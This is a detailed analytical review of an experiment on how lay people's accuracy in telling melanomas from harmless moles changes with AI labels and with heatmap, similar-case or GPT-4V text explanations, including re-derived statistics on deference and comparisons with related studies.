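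Heatmaps meant to show which parts of an image the language model itself used are less dependable than those for ordinary image classifiers. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heatmaps for medical models that read both images and text. It checked whether the highlighted areas overlapped the medical finding more than they overlapped shifted or random boxes, whether they fell inside outlines drawn by radiologists, and whether covering them changed the model's output. Every one of these models failed at least one check, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three.

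GPT-4V's explanations can support a wrong label without including false clinical signs. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained false signs but frequently cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. Accurate descriptions can also support a wrong label. According to figures from Caraviello and colleagues, many melanomas are symmetrical or evenly coloured. If the classifier labels one of these a nevus, the explanation can correctly cite its symmetry or even colour as evidence.

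The best remaining clue to a wrong prediction is what the text leaves out. Diameter and change are hard to judge from a single photograph, so a full explanation would usually cover asymmetry, border and colour. If a text supporting "melanoma" mentions only colour, the shape and border may not have supported that prediction. A reader who remembers the rule could check those two signs on the photograph. But GPT-4V might have left out a sign because it pointed the other way, because it was hard to see or because the model was not certain of it, and the reader can't tell which from the text.

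### One-sided evidence

All three methods filter out evidence against the label. GradCAM sets negative cells to zero, the retrieval program probably excluded cases with the other diagnosis, and the prompt told GPT-4V to skip signs without visual evidence. A user therefore has to judge the classifier using only evidence in its favour, and when the classifier mislabels a benign mole that resembles a melanoma, that evidence is both strong and accurate.

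The explanations also differ in how much checking they leave to the user. A heatmap shows a region to inspect but gives no reason, and similar cases leave the user to compare them with the lesion. The text makes that comparison for the user in the terms of the ABCDE rule, so it is the easiest to check against the photograph and also the easiest to accept without checking.

### How dermatologists rated the explanations

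Xu and colleagues asked three dermatologists, each with at least two years of experience, to score every heatmap, set of similar cases and text from 1 to 5. They scored *correctness* (how accurate the explanation was for the skin image) and *informativeness* (how much it could support a diagnosis). The researchers averaged the three dermatologists' scores on each measure and counted an explanation as high quality if both averages were at least 3.

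The dermatologists agreed only moderately. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

*P* is how often two raters give the same score, and *P*ₑ is how often they would do so by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The values were 0.42 and 0.37, apparently for correctness and informativeness respectively. If two raters would agree 30% of the time by chance, they agreed about 59% and 56% of the time. Fleiss' kappa may make the ratings look less consistent than they were, because it treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5.

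Sorting the explanations into only two groups adds to the uncertainty. If the dermatologists rate an explanation 3, 3 and 3 for correctness, it can count as high quality, but if one of them gives it a 2, the average drops to 2.67 and it counts as low quality. Some explanations probably landed in the wrong group, which would tend to hide any real difference in how users responded to good and bad explanations. The comparison matters most for wrong labels, but the pool had so few mislabelled photographs that each method produced only about 14 explanations of wrong labels to divide between high and low quality.

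An explanation can be rated highly even when the label is wrong, and Xu and colleagues show an example for each of the three methods. This can happen because the dermatologists rated the explanation against the picture, and an accurate remark about an uneven border is still accurate when the lesion is a nevus. For the same reason, the ratings do not measure faithfulness. A heatmap that covers the mole could score well even if the classifier had relied on the surrounding skin.

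## How does lay accuracy change when the AI is right and when it is wrong?

Xu and colleagues found that AI advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% with all four displays combined, a gain of 6.1 percentage points with a margin of error of about 1.2. On a set of 12 photographs, the average person went from 8.4 correct answers to 9.1. People's confidence rose by only 1.5 points.

Across the four displays, accuracy rose by an average of 10.6 percentage points on the ten photographs that the AI labelled correctly and fell by 17.0 points on the two that it got wrong. That is about one more correct answer per person when the AI was right, and about one fewer for every three people when it was wrong.

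These changes put the gap between right and wrong advice at 27.6 points. Xu and colleagues report 23.3 points in their main text, but only for people who saw just the label and confidence score. The gap was wider with every kind of explanation.

### Which participants the figures describe

The before-and-after figures seem to cover only the roughly 311 Human-First participants. If they had also included the AI-First participants, whose accuracy changed by 0.2 points between decisions, the gain would have been about 3 points.

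The standard errors also fit 311 participants better than 623. The score of someone who is right 70% of the time would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points on 12 photographs. The standard error of the average would then be about 0.75 points with 311 people and 0.53 with 623, and Xu and colleagues report 0.8.

At the first decision, AI-First participants, who had the AI's advice, were 5.4 points more accurate than Human-First participants, who had not yet seen it. Both groups were seeing the photographs for the first time, so a second look cannot explain the difference, and most of the 6.1-point gain probably came from the advice itself. Xu and colleagues made this comparison only for overall accuracy, so the evidence for the loss from wrong advice still comes only from the before-and-after figures.

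### Fewer false alarms, but no more melanomas found

Nearly all of the gain came from nevi, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55). The margin of error for melanomas is 1.8 points, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large improvement.

Lay people seem to have started by calling too many moles melanoma, which left more mistakes to correct among the nevi. The researchers' statistical models imply that a white woman aged 25 to 34 with no experience of skin disease and a score of 0 for attitudes to AI would classify 62% of nevi and 78% of melanomas correctly without advice. She would therefore call 58% of the photographs melanoma, when the true share was 50%. She is probably fairly typical, because her average accuracy of 70% matches the participants' actual starting accuracy.

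The tutorial on the ABCDE rule may have contributed to this. Many harmless lesions show at least one of the signs, so a beginner who treats any single sign as proof of melanoma will raise many false alarms.

With the AI's help, people were better at telling melanomas from nevi. They recognised more nevi without missing more melanomas. If the advice had only made them more reluctant to answer "melanoma", they would have missed more melanomas too.

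In the earlier example of 2,000 moles, 10 of them melanomas, an 11-point gain on nevi would prevent about 220 false alarms, while a half-point gain on melanomas would rarely find another one. People might respond differently when melanomas are that rare, but these results suggest the advice would reduce worry and appointments rather than catch more cancers.

### Does wrong advice hurt more than right advice helps?

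According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi has said that the AI hurts people's performance more when it is wrong than it helps when it is right. This is true for a single photograph, where accuracy fell by an average of 17.0 points when the AI was wrong and rose by an average of 10.6 points when it was right. But the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, so over the whole experiment people gained about three correct answers for every one they lost.

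The balance would change with a worse AI. If *p* is the share of photographs that it labels correctly, the gains and losses cancel out when

10.6*p* = 17.0(1 − *p*),

which gives a *p* of about 62%. Below that, advice with the same effects would make people less accurate overall.

About 70% of participants' first answers were right, so there were more right answers for wrong advice to change than wrong answers for right advice to correct. Accuracy could therefore fall more with wrong advice than it rose with right advice, even if people followed both equally readily.

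Suppose someone working alone classifies 70% of the photographs correctly, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, and then adopts the AI's answer in half of all disagreements. Right advice raises their accuracy from 70% to 85%, and wrong advice lowers it to 35%. The loss is more than twice the gain, even though this person treats right and wrong advice the same way.

The 27.6-point gap is not by itself evidence of automation bias, because anyone who uses the advice at all will show a gap, even someone who follows it only when it is right.

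### How often people switched to the AI's answer

The *switching rate* is a more direct measure of deference. It counts only the photographs on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's label, and it is the share of these on which the person then adopted the label. If *b* is a person's accuracy without advice and *s* is the switching rate, then

gain from right advice = *s*(right) × (1 − *b*(right))

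loss from wrong advice = *s*(wrong) × *b*(wrong).

Here "right" and "wrong" refer to whether the AI labelled a photograph correctly. The equations assume that nobody abandoned an answer the AI agreed with. If some people did, the true switching rates were higher.

Xu and colleagues report changes in accuracy but not switching rates. The rates could be calculated from participants' individual answers, which the researchers prepared for release on the data-sharing site Figshare. Until someone does that, the published averages narrow the range of possible rates. The averages don't include people's accuracy without advice on the photographs that the AI got wrong. Each row below uses a different assumed value for this accuracy, with the rest calculated from the starting accuracy of 69.7% and the changes of 10.6 and 17.0 points.

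| Unaided accuracy where the AI was wrong (assumed) | Unaided accuracy where the AI was right | Switching to right advice | Switching to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 35% | 24% |
| 60% | 72% | 37% | 28% |
| 50% | 74% | 40% | 34% |
| 40% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| 30% | 78% | 47% | 57% |

People switched to right and wrong advice at equal rates if their unaided accuracy on the AI's mistakes was about 39%. If it was higher, they were more likely to switch to right advice than to wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Guessing would give 50%, and accuracy would fall below 39% only if the photographs misled people, as a dysplastic nevus could. But Xu and colleagues found lesions with atypical features on which people did better than the AI. Lay people therefore probably had a slight ability to recognise bad advice, though with only two AI mistakes per person,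 the averages can't rule out that they had none.

In every row, the estimated switching rate for right and wrong advice combined is between 32% and 49%. Lay people therefore kept their own answer at least half the time when the AI disagreed with them, so "deference" is a strong word for the average participant's behavior.

If people switched equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, the equations reduce to

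change in accuracy = *s* × (the AI's accuracy − the person's own accuracy).

The AI was right on 83.3% of the photographs, 13.6 points above people's starting accuracy of 69.7%. People improved by 6.1 points, so *s* would be about 45% (6.1/13.6).

This rate also partly explains why the gain was mostly on nevi. A typical person who started at 62% on nevi and 78% on melanomas would gain about 10 points on nevi and 3 on melanomas if the AI was equally accurate on both. The actual gains were 11.1 and 0.5. Even indiscriminate switching would have helped much more with nevi, because people were further behind the AI on them.

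### Light and dark skin

Before they saw the advice, participants were 3.3 points more accurate on light skin than on dark skin. Afterwards the gap was 1.7 points. Xu and colleagues present this as a reduction of almost half and note that only the first gap is statistically significant.

That contrast does not establish that the gap shrank. That would require a significant difference between the two gaps, and there is none in the researchers' own model (p = 0.356). The same table lists the gap as widening by 0.6 points, which contradicts the two gaps and is probably a misprint. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points on dark skin and, calculated from the gaps, by about 5.3 points on light skin. The difference of 1.6 points could well be due to chance.

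A reduction of this size is still plausible. If an AI is equally accurate on light and dark skin, people who switch to its answer in 45% of disagreements will close 45% of the gap in their own accuracy between the two, from 3.3 points to 1.8. They can do this without learning anything about how melanoma looks on dark skin.

Lay people would take on an AI's inequalities in the same way. If the ordinarily trained classifier's 9.1-point gap had favored light skin, and people had switched to its answers at the same rate, their own gap would have grown to about 6 points. Xu and colleagues used fair training and also selected the photographs so that the AI's results would be fair across skin tones.

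Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which an AI with 84% accuracy narrowed the gap between skin tones in primary care physicians' diagnoses, while one with 47% accuracy widened it.

### Would it have been better to follow the AI every time?

Participants would have scored 83.3% if they had followed the AI on every photograph, because the researchers had fixed its accuracy at that level in advance. They scored 7.5 points lower when they combined its advice with their own judgment.

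To be more accurate than an AI that is right 10 times in 12, a person has to overrule its wrong answers at more than five times the rate of its right ones. Participants overruled wrong answers only 1.1 to 2.7 times as often as right ones, depending on the row of the switching table.

Judged by overall accuracy, the average participant deferred too little to the AI. Out of 12 photographs, they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice (which Parasuraman and Riley call disuse) between 1.2 and 2 times, and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice (misuse) about 0.3 times. People did lose accuracy when the AI was wrong, as Xu and colleagues say, but someone who resisted all advice to avoid that loss would have been less accurate overall.

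However, overall accuracy gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm. Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the AI's mistakes were of each kind. Suppose a participant saw six melanomas and the AI missed two of them. Always following the AI would have caught 67% of the melanomas, fewer than the 78% or so that a typical person caught with the advice. If the AI had instead missed one melanoma and raised one false alarm, always following it would have caught 83%. The policy that produces the most correct answers might therefore not be the better one for a patient.

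Following the AI also helps only if it judges lesions better than the user does, and a lay user at home rarely knows whether it does. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) reports that three AI models classified between 57% and 72% of skin lesions correctly in a comparison with physicians on 1,117 cases. General-purpose language models may do worse. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), the dermatologist Magnus Lynch gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 two images of each of 200 lesions and asked them to choose one of six diagnoses. They diagnosed 84 and 85 lesions correctly, or about 42%. An image classifier first published in 2015, which Lynch had trained further on skin images, diagnosed 125 correctly.

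These percentages are not directly comparable with the 83.3% in the lay experiment, because choosing among several diagnoses is harder than choosing between two. Lynch's benign lesions were also difficult cases that a doctor had thought worth a biopsy. But one of the 200 was an invasive melanoma on an ear, and both language models classified it as a harmless growth and generated advice that the patient could go home.

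## Which explanation makes lay users defer most?

People who read the language model's text gained the most when the classifier was right and lost the most when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues report these average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| GradCAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
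| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The last column follows from the other two, because everyone saw ten right labels and two wrong ones. For the text,

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7.

The same sum reproduces the other overall figures to within about a tenth of a point, so the overall ranking is not separate evidence.

The displays rank in the same order whether the AI was right or wrong. If the displays made no difference and the two columns were unrelated, the orders would match by chance one time in 24. But the same people produced both columns, so a display whose group happened to include more suggestible people would rank high in both.

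### Switching rates for each display

The switching rate is the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's label. It can be estimated for each display in the same way as for all four together. According to the statistical model for overall accuracy, the heatmap group started 2.5 points above the label-only group, and the other two groups started 1.5 points below the label-only group. The table assumes that people working alone would have correctly classified half of the lesions that the AI got wrong.

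| Display | Accuracy without advice | Switching to right advice | Switching to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score only | 70% | 33% | 29% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72% | 41% | 31% |
| Similar cases | 68% | 39% | 34% |
| Language model's text | 68% | 48% | 42% |

The text raised both switching rates by almost half compared with the label alone. A different assumption about how accurate people are unaided on cases the AI gets wrong would change the rates but hardly affect this comparison. On these averages, the text made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at choosing when to.

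The heatmap group looks the most selective, but that depends partly on its higher starting accuracy, which could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Greater deference raised overall accuracy because the AI was better at the task than the participants. But because the text group had started behind the label-only group, it finished only about 1.4 points ahead. The heatmap group had the highest accuracy both at the start and at the end. Xu and colleagues found no significant differences in final accuracy between the displays.

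### How accurate must the AI be for the text to help?

Compared with the label alone, the text added 4.8 points to the gain from right advice and 6.5 points to the loss from wrong advice. If *p* is the share of photographs that the AI labels correctly, the two displays give the same overall benefit when

4.8*p* = 6.5(1 − *p*),

which gives a *p* of 6.5/11.3, or about 57.5%. With a more accurate AI, people do better with the text. With a less accurate one, they do better with the label alone.

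An AI that is right 57.5% of the time would make people less accurate with either display. By the same method, the AI must be right more than 61% of the time for the text to improve on no advice, and more than 63% for the label alone. So whenever the advice helps, people would be more accurate on average with the text. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise by about 10 points with the text and 6 with the label alone.

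This calculation assumes that people would react to each right or wrong label as they did in the experiment, however often the AI was wrong. But someone who kept noticing mistakes would probably follow the AI less. A worse classifier would also fail on easier photographs, where more people would start with the right answer and could switch to the AI's wrong one.

The break-even point is also very uncertain because both differences have wide margins of error. The data are consistent with the text adding 2 points to the gain and 12 to the loss, which would put the break-even point at 86%, slightly above the AI's accuracy in the experiment.

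The calculation also treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm. Over 12 photographs, each person gave about 0.48 more correct answers with the text than with the label alone when the AI was right, and 0.13 fewer when it was wrong. In the worst case, all the extra correct answers would be avoided false alarms and all the extra mistakes would be missed melanomas. The label alone would then be better for anyone who considers one missed melanoma as bad as four false alarms, and most people would consider it far worse.

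The worst case is not certain. If people reacted to melanomas and nevi the same way, and the classifier caught more than 57.5% of melanomas, the text would also help them find more melanomas than the label alone. But participants overall improved on nevi and hardly at all on melanomas, and Xu and colleagues do not report each display's results by diagnosis. The averages therefore cannot show which display would lead to fewer missed melanomas.

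### Could the differences be due to chance?

In the main test, the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 34.5 points with the text and 23.2 points with the label alone. The difference was 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6, p = 0.032).

The direct comparisons between the text and the label alone are less clear, since neither difference is significant. When the AI was wrong, people lost 6.2 points more with the text, after adjustment for their backgrounds (interval from 13.7 points more to 1.3 points less, p = 0.108). When the AI was right, they gained 5.1 points more with the text (p = 0.183).

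The gap can be significant even when neither of its two parts is, because the two differences add up to 11.3 points while the margin of error grows only from 7.5 to 10.3. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that the text made people follow the AI more, but does not establish that it made wrong advice more harmful.

Even the result for the gap is fragile. Xu and colleagues compared each of three explanations with the label alone. If none had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 14%. A simple correction would divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.017. The researchers do not mention a correction, and their p-values match uncorrected ones.

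The margin of error for the gap may also be too narrow. People who follow advice readily should gain more when it is right and lose more when it is wrong, so the gap should vary more between people than if gains and losses were unrelated. A mixed model that lets people differ only in their baseline cannot capture this, and the published margins are close to what unrelated gains and losses would produce. In a rough calculation, a correlation of −0.2 across people between the change in accuracy under right advice and the change under wrong advice would raise the p-value to about 0.05.

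All these tests compare the text explanation with the label alone. The text explanation's gap was also 9.7 points wider than the heatmap's and 6.6 points wider than that of similar cases. The margins of error for these differences would be 10 or 11 points, so the text has not been shown to cause more deference than either of the other explanations.

### The smaller figure for the text

Xu and colleagues also report a smaller estimate, writing that accuracy fell 4.8 points more with the text than with the label alone "when AI becomes inaccurate" (p = 0.035). They describe this as a difference between two differences, so it should be the same quantity as the 11.3 points.

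The table behind the second estimate suggests a mistake. It lists the 4.8 points as an increase and gives a baseline of 8.7 points for the label alone, although the gap for that display was 23.2. The 4.8 and 8.7 closely match the results for right advice, where people gained 8.6 points with the label alone and 4.8 more with the text. The table's 4.5-point margin of error is also about what one would expect from averages over ten photographs, and too small for averages over two.

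The second estimate therefore probably measures only the extra gain when the AI was right. If so, it is evidence that the text made good advice more useful, but not about whether the text made bad advice more harmful.

It would also change what the direct comparisons show. The model behind them used the same margin of error, about 7.5 points, for right and wrong advice. If the true margin for right advice is 4.5 points, the margin for wrong advice must be nearly 10 to give the same total uncertainty. The extra loss of 6.2 points would then be even less certain than its published p-value implies. Anyone with the participants' individual answers could check this by analysing right and wrong advice separately.

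### Deferential participants and the quality of the explanations

A third measure is the share of deferential participants, those whose final answers were wrong on both of the AI's mistakes. This share was highest in the text group. It was 7.1 percentage points lower with the label alone, 7.4 points lower with heatmaps and 4.0 points lower with similar cases, but none of these differences is significant (p-values from 0.169 to 0.433).

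When the label was right but the dermatologists rated the explanation as low quality, people gained about 9 points more with the text than with similar cases, and about 11 points more than with heatmaps. Both differences are significant, though the p-values are smaller in the main text (0.011 and 0.002) than in the supplementary table (0.041 and 0.020).

When the label was wrong and the explanation was of high quality, people lost 12 points more with the text than with a heatmap (p = 0.033). This is the only significant result in which people lost more from wrong advice with the text than with another display. It is one of eight comparisons in the same table and depends on a few photographs.

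Zewe reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. In the model, when the AI was right, people gained nearly 10 points more from low-quality texts than from high-quality ones, which offers some support for this. But the researchers did not assign quality at random. Each photograph had one text, so the low-quality texts accompanied different photographs from the high-quality ones. If those photographs were harder, people would have had more wrong answers to correct, whatever the text contained. Quality also did not significantly change the text's advantage over the other explanations.

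### Confidence in wrong answers

The text and the label alone each raised people's overall confidence by about 1.9 points. But when the AI was wrong, people's confidence matched their accuracy less well with the text than with the other three displays combined (p < 0.001).

Xu and colleagues used a correlation to measure how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. It is positive if more confident people tend to be more accurate and negative if they tend to be less accurate. If they compared all of the roughly 156 people who saw the text with the other 467, the difference they found would be about as large as a drop in the correlation from 0 to −0.34.

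This is the clearest statistical difference between the text and the other displays when the AI was wrong, but it concerns how confident people were, not how often they followed the AI. People can be equally likely to accept a wrong label with two displays but more certain of it with one.

### Heatmaps and similar cases compared with the label alone

Neither heatmaps nor similar cases differed detectably from the label alone:

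| Explanation | Change in the gap between right and wrong advice | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM heatmap | 1.6 points wider | 9.3 narrower to 12.5 wider | 0.778 |
| Similar cases | 4.7 points wider | 5.5 narrower to 15.0 wider | 0.367 |
| Language model's text | 11.3 points wider | 1.0 to 21.6 wider | 0.032 |

The intervals for heatmaps and similar cases are too wide to show that these explanations are harmless. Both include an effect as large as the 11.3 points estimated for the text, but also a narrower gap, which would mean less deference than with the label alone. The experiment also cannot show whether similar cases cause more deference than heatmaps, because their gaps differ by only about 3 points.

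In Xu and colleagues' study, similar cases had the second-largest loss from wrong advice, at 17.0 points, compared with 15.3 for heatmaps and 14.6 for the label alone. These differences are small enough to be chance, but if anything they count against the paper's suggestion that designers of tools for the public might favour similar cases because these encourage people to compare pictures actively.

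### The published article and the strength of the evidence

*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) gives figures from the journal article that match the preprint's for the text and for the loss with the label alone. It reports that the difference between the text and the label alone was not statistically significant for physicians. It doesn't include this caution for lay users, although the preprint's test of 21.1 against 14.6 was not significant either. Readers could easily think the extra harm from the text is better established than it is.

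There is moderate evidence that the text increases deference compared with the label alone. The estimated effect is large and appears with both right and wrong advice, but the main test would not remain statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons. The evidence for the extra benefit from right advice is probably stronger.

The evidence for extra harm from wrong advice is weaker, and the estimate of what happens when a language model's explanation supports a wrong label comes from only about 14 texts. An unusually persuasive text would affect only the group that read it, whereas an unusually deceptive mole would affect all the groups, because every display used the same pool of photographs.

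The experiment does not establish whether heatmaps or similar cases increase or reduce deference. Compared with having no advice, people's overall accuracy rose by 5.5 points with heatmaps and 6.3 points with similar cases (both p < 0.001). But it also rose by 4.8 points with the label alone, so most of the benefit may have come from the AI's answer rather than the explanation.

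## Why might a written explanation persuade more than a picture?

Xu and colleagues give an example in which the classifier labelled a dysplastic nevus a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation presented the mole's asymmetry, colour and border as signs of the disease. Participants had learned these signs in the tutorial, and anyone who looked at the photograph again could probably find them.

### How a true remark can support a false label

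To a beginner, finding the signs seems to confirm the label. But it confirms only that the mole is uneven, and atypical moles are often uneven too. To judge the label, the reader needs to know how much more common each sign is among melanomas than among other lesions. Dividing one share by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, the number by which the sign multiplies the odds of melanoma. It follows from the figures by Caraviello and colleagues:

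| Sign | Melanomas that show it | Other lesions that show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 57% | 28% | 2.0 |
| Border | 57% | 29% | 2.0 |
| Colour | 65% | 41% | 1.6 |

If the signs were independent, all three together would multiply the odds of melanoma by about 6.3. In the experiment's pool of photographs, half of which show melanomas, that would raise the probability of melanoma from 50% to 86%. In a group where only 10 of 2,000 moles are melanomas, it would raise the probability from 0.5% to about 3%.

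Both results are too high for the mole in the example. The signs tend to occur together, so the second and third add less evidence than the first. Also, the most likely alternative to melanoma here is an atypical mole, which often has the same ragged edge and mottled colour. If a sign were as common among atypical moles as among melanomas, its likelihood ratio would be 1 and it would not change the odds. Readers can make that comparison only if they know that atypical moles exist and what they look like.

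The reader may also count the same evidence twice. If the classifier chose "melanoma" because of the ragged edge, text that mentions the edge adds no evidence beyond the label. If the classifier correctly labels 85% of melanomas and 85% of nevi, a "melanoma" label alone raises the probability of melanoma from 50% to 85%. A reader who also counts the three signs as separate evidence would overestimate it at 97%.

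GPT-4V justified whichever label it received, so the value of its explanation as evidence also depends on how often it would have written a similar one for a nevus that the classifier had mislabelled. If it could nearly always find an uneven edge or a second shade of brown, a list of such signs is almost no evidence that the label is right.

One example cannot show that the text misled people, though. Xu and colleagues chose this example from the cases in which people followed the AI's mistake, and people who saw a heatmap may have made the same mistake about that mole.

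### Poor explanations did not put people off

If people judged the reasons on their merits, a poor explanation should make them less willing to follow the label, so they would gain less when the label was right and lose less when it was wrong. The dermatologists' ratings allow a rough test. When the label was right, the text had a clear advantage if the explanations were poor, but most of it disappeared if they were good. With good explanations, people gained only 3.6 points more with the text than with similar cases, and 0.6 points less than with heatmaps.

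The statistical model that Xu and colleagues used also gives the difference that quality made within each display. The table compares low-quality explanations with high-quality ones:

| Display | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM heatmap | 2.3 points smaller | 8.5 points larger |
| Similar cases | 3.9 points larger | 7.2 points larger |
| Language model's text | 9.6 points larger | 1.1 points larger |

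Only the smaller gain with heatmaps is in the direction one would expect if people judged the explanations critically. When the label was wrong, people lost at least as much with poor explanations as with good ones, whichever type of explanation they saw. But each of these differences has a margin of error of roughly 9 points or more, and the poor explanations came with different photographs from the good ones. The results therefore give no sign that people noticed poor explanations, and they don't establish that people were worse at noticing poor texts than poor pictures.

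The low-quality group also combines different faults, since a text could fall into it just for being vague or just for being inaccurate. Zewe describes the explanations that convinced lay people as "vague or generic", which covers only the first fault.

According to Zewe, people were more confident about their wrong answers when they had the language model's help. But the preprint tests the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can worsen without any rise in average confidence. Suppose that half the participants accept a wrong label and that everyone starts out 75% confident, so confidence is unrelated to accuracy. If the text then raises confidence to 80% among those who accept the label and lowers it to 70% among those who reject it, the average is still 75%, but the people who are wrong are now more confident.

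Something like this would fit the finding that the text raised overall confidence by about as much as the label alone did. It could still matter for safety, because someone who wrongly believes a melanoma is harmless may see a doctor anyway if they are unsure.

### The researchers' account: ease, fluency and attention

Xu and colleagues suggest that people find a story easier to accept than pictures they have to interpret or compare. They think fluent writing can create an "illusion of understanding". They also suggest that a phrase such as "irregular border" changes what the reader sees, so that an edge that had seemed unremarkable now looks irregular.

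These ideas are reasonable, but the experiment compared whole displays and did not isolate any of them. Testing the role of fluency would have required texts that gave the same reasons in clumsier language. The researchers did ask participants whether the explanations helped them understand how the AI worked and how reliable it was, which could reveal an illusion of understanding, but they did not compare these ratings between displays in the main results.

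The researchers also do not show that people put in less effort with the text, either by deciding more quickly or by checking less. They had data on how long people took to decide, which they used to analyse the order of advice. Even a difference in time would be hard to interpret, because reading takes longer than glancing at a heatmap.

To test whether the text changes what people see, researchers would need to ask them about the mole itself. Participants could rate how irregular the border is, read the text and rate it again. A rating that rose after the text mentioned the border, but not after a heatmap marked the same edge, would support the idea. In this experiment, however, participants gave only a diagnosis and their confidence in it. Someone who switched to "melanoma" may have come to see the border differently, or may have seen it the same way and decided that the AI knew better.

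Orson Xu, the lead author, offered another possible reason when he told Columbia DBMI that for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". In Zewe's article, he says that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts can use the explanation to form an opinion. This does not quite match the main results for lay people, which seem to come from the Human-First participants. They had committed to an answer before they saw the text, so it changed opinions they already had, although those opinions may have been weak.

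### Doctors and students reading chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compares text with heatmaps more directly. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a GradCAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants rated the finding as absent, maybe present or definitely present.

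Every participant used all four displays, so differences in skill between groups could not distort the comparison. The statistical model also accounted for some X-rays being harder than others. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier produced every suggestion.

When the AI was wrong about an X-ray, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with the text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together (both p < 0.05). The mole experiment has no evidence this strong that text can mislead more than a picture, since its overall difference between text and heatmaps under wrong advice was not significant. Across all the X-rays, including those where the AI was right, the four displays did not differ significantly.

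The text explanation only slightly increased how often people agreed with the AI. They agreed with 67.3% of its suggestions when they had the text and an average of 63.8% otherwise, a difference of less than one X-ray in 20. An expert who was always right would have agreed with 70%, so people erred more in which suggestions they accepted than in how many.

Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. The results resemble the example of the atypical mole. When the AI was wrong but the text was fairly accurate, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps. As in the mole experiment, a poor text did less than a poor heatmap to discourage people from accepting a correct suggestion.

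Participants also liked the text, on average ranking it first of the four displays and the heatmap last. They judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. That fits the idea that text makes a system seem more competent. The simplest version of the effort account has less support, because people took longer per X-ray with the text (42.8 seconds) than with heatmaps (39.6) or no explanation (36.0). But they may have spent the extra seconds reading the text rather than checking it.

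The result for the combined display is the most informative about the cause. People resisted wrong advice better when they saw a heatmap with the text, though the heatmap should have made little difference if the text misled them simply by being fluent. Among cases where the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice, they were 7.1 points more accurate with the combination than with the text alone. Kayser and colleagues think that people used the two together to detect mistakes. For example, someone who knows where the disease should appear could see that a heatmap marks the wrong part of the lung, and so come to doubt a plausible-sounding text.

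### Explanations of a chatbot's answers

Most people encounter written explanations in chatbots, which give the answer and the reasons together. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants looked for sources and took contradictions as a sign that an answer was unreliable. One said that more explanation would make it easier to rely on the answer.

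The researchers then tested these features on 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. They varied whether its answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Each person saw different combinations. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

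Kim and colleagues found that adding reasons to an answer can increase lay people's deference in a task with no medical content, but they did not compare text with pictures. They also describe an earlier fact-checking experiment by Si et al., with 16 people in each condition, which found that a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, including the wrong ones.

By contrast, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves than when the explanations were consistent or absent. Only three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not assigned these at random. Still, the result suggests that lay readers can use a warning sign in the text if they are able to recognise it. They can notice that two statements conflict without knowing the subject, but they need some knowledge of it to recognise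 that an uneven border is common in harmless moles.

Kim and colleagues also point out that developers often train language models on people's preferences between answers, and that people tend to favour longer, more detailed explanations. Such training could make a model's text more appealing but no more useful for catching mistakes. Length itself is unlikely to explain the result with moles, because the researchers had told GPT-4V to answer as briefly as possible.

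### Was it the text, or the instructions behind it?

The effect in the mole experiment may have come from the confident tone of the explanations, since GPT-4V's instructions did not allow for any doubt in the text. More cautious text might have persuaded people less. Everyone in the text group read explanations written under the same instructions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the instructions.

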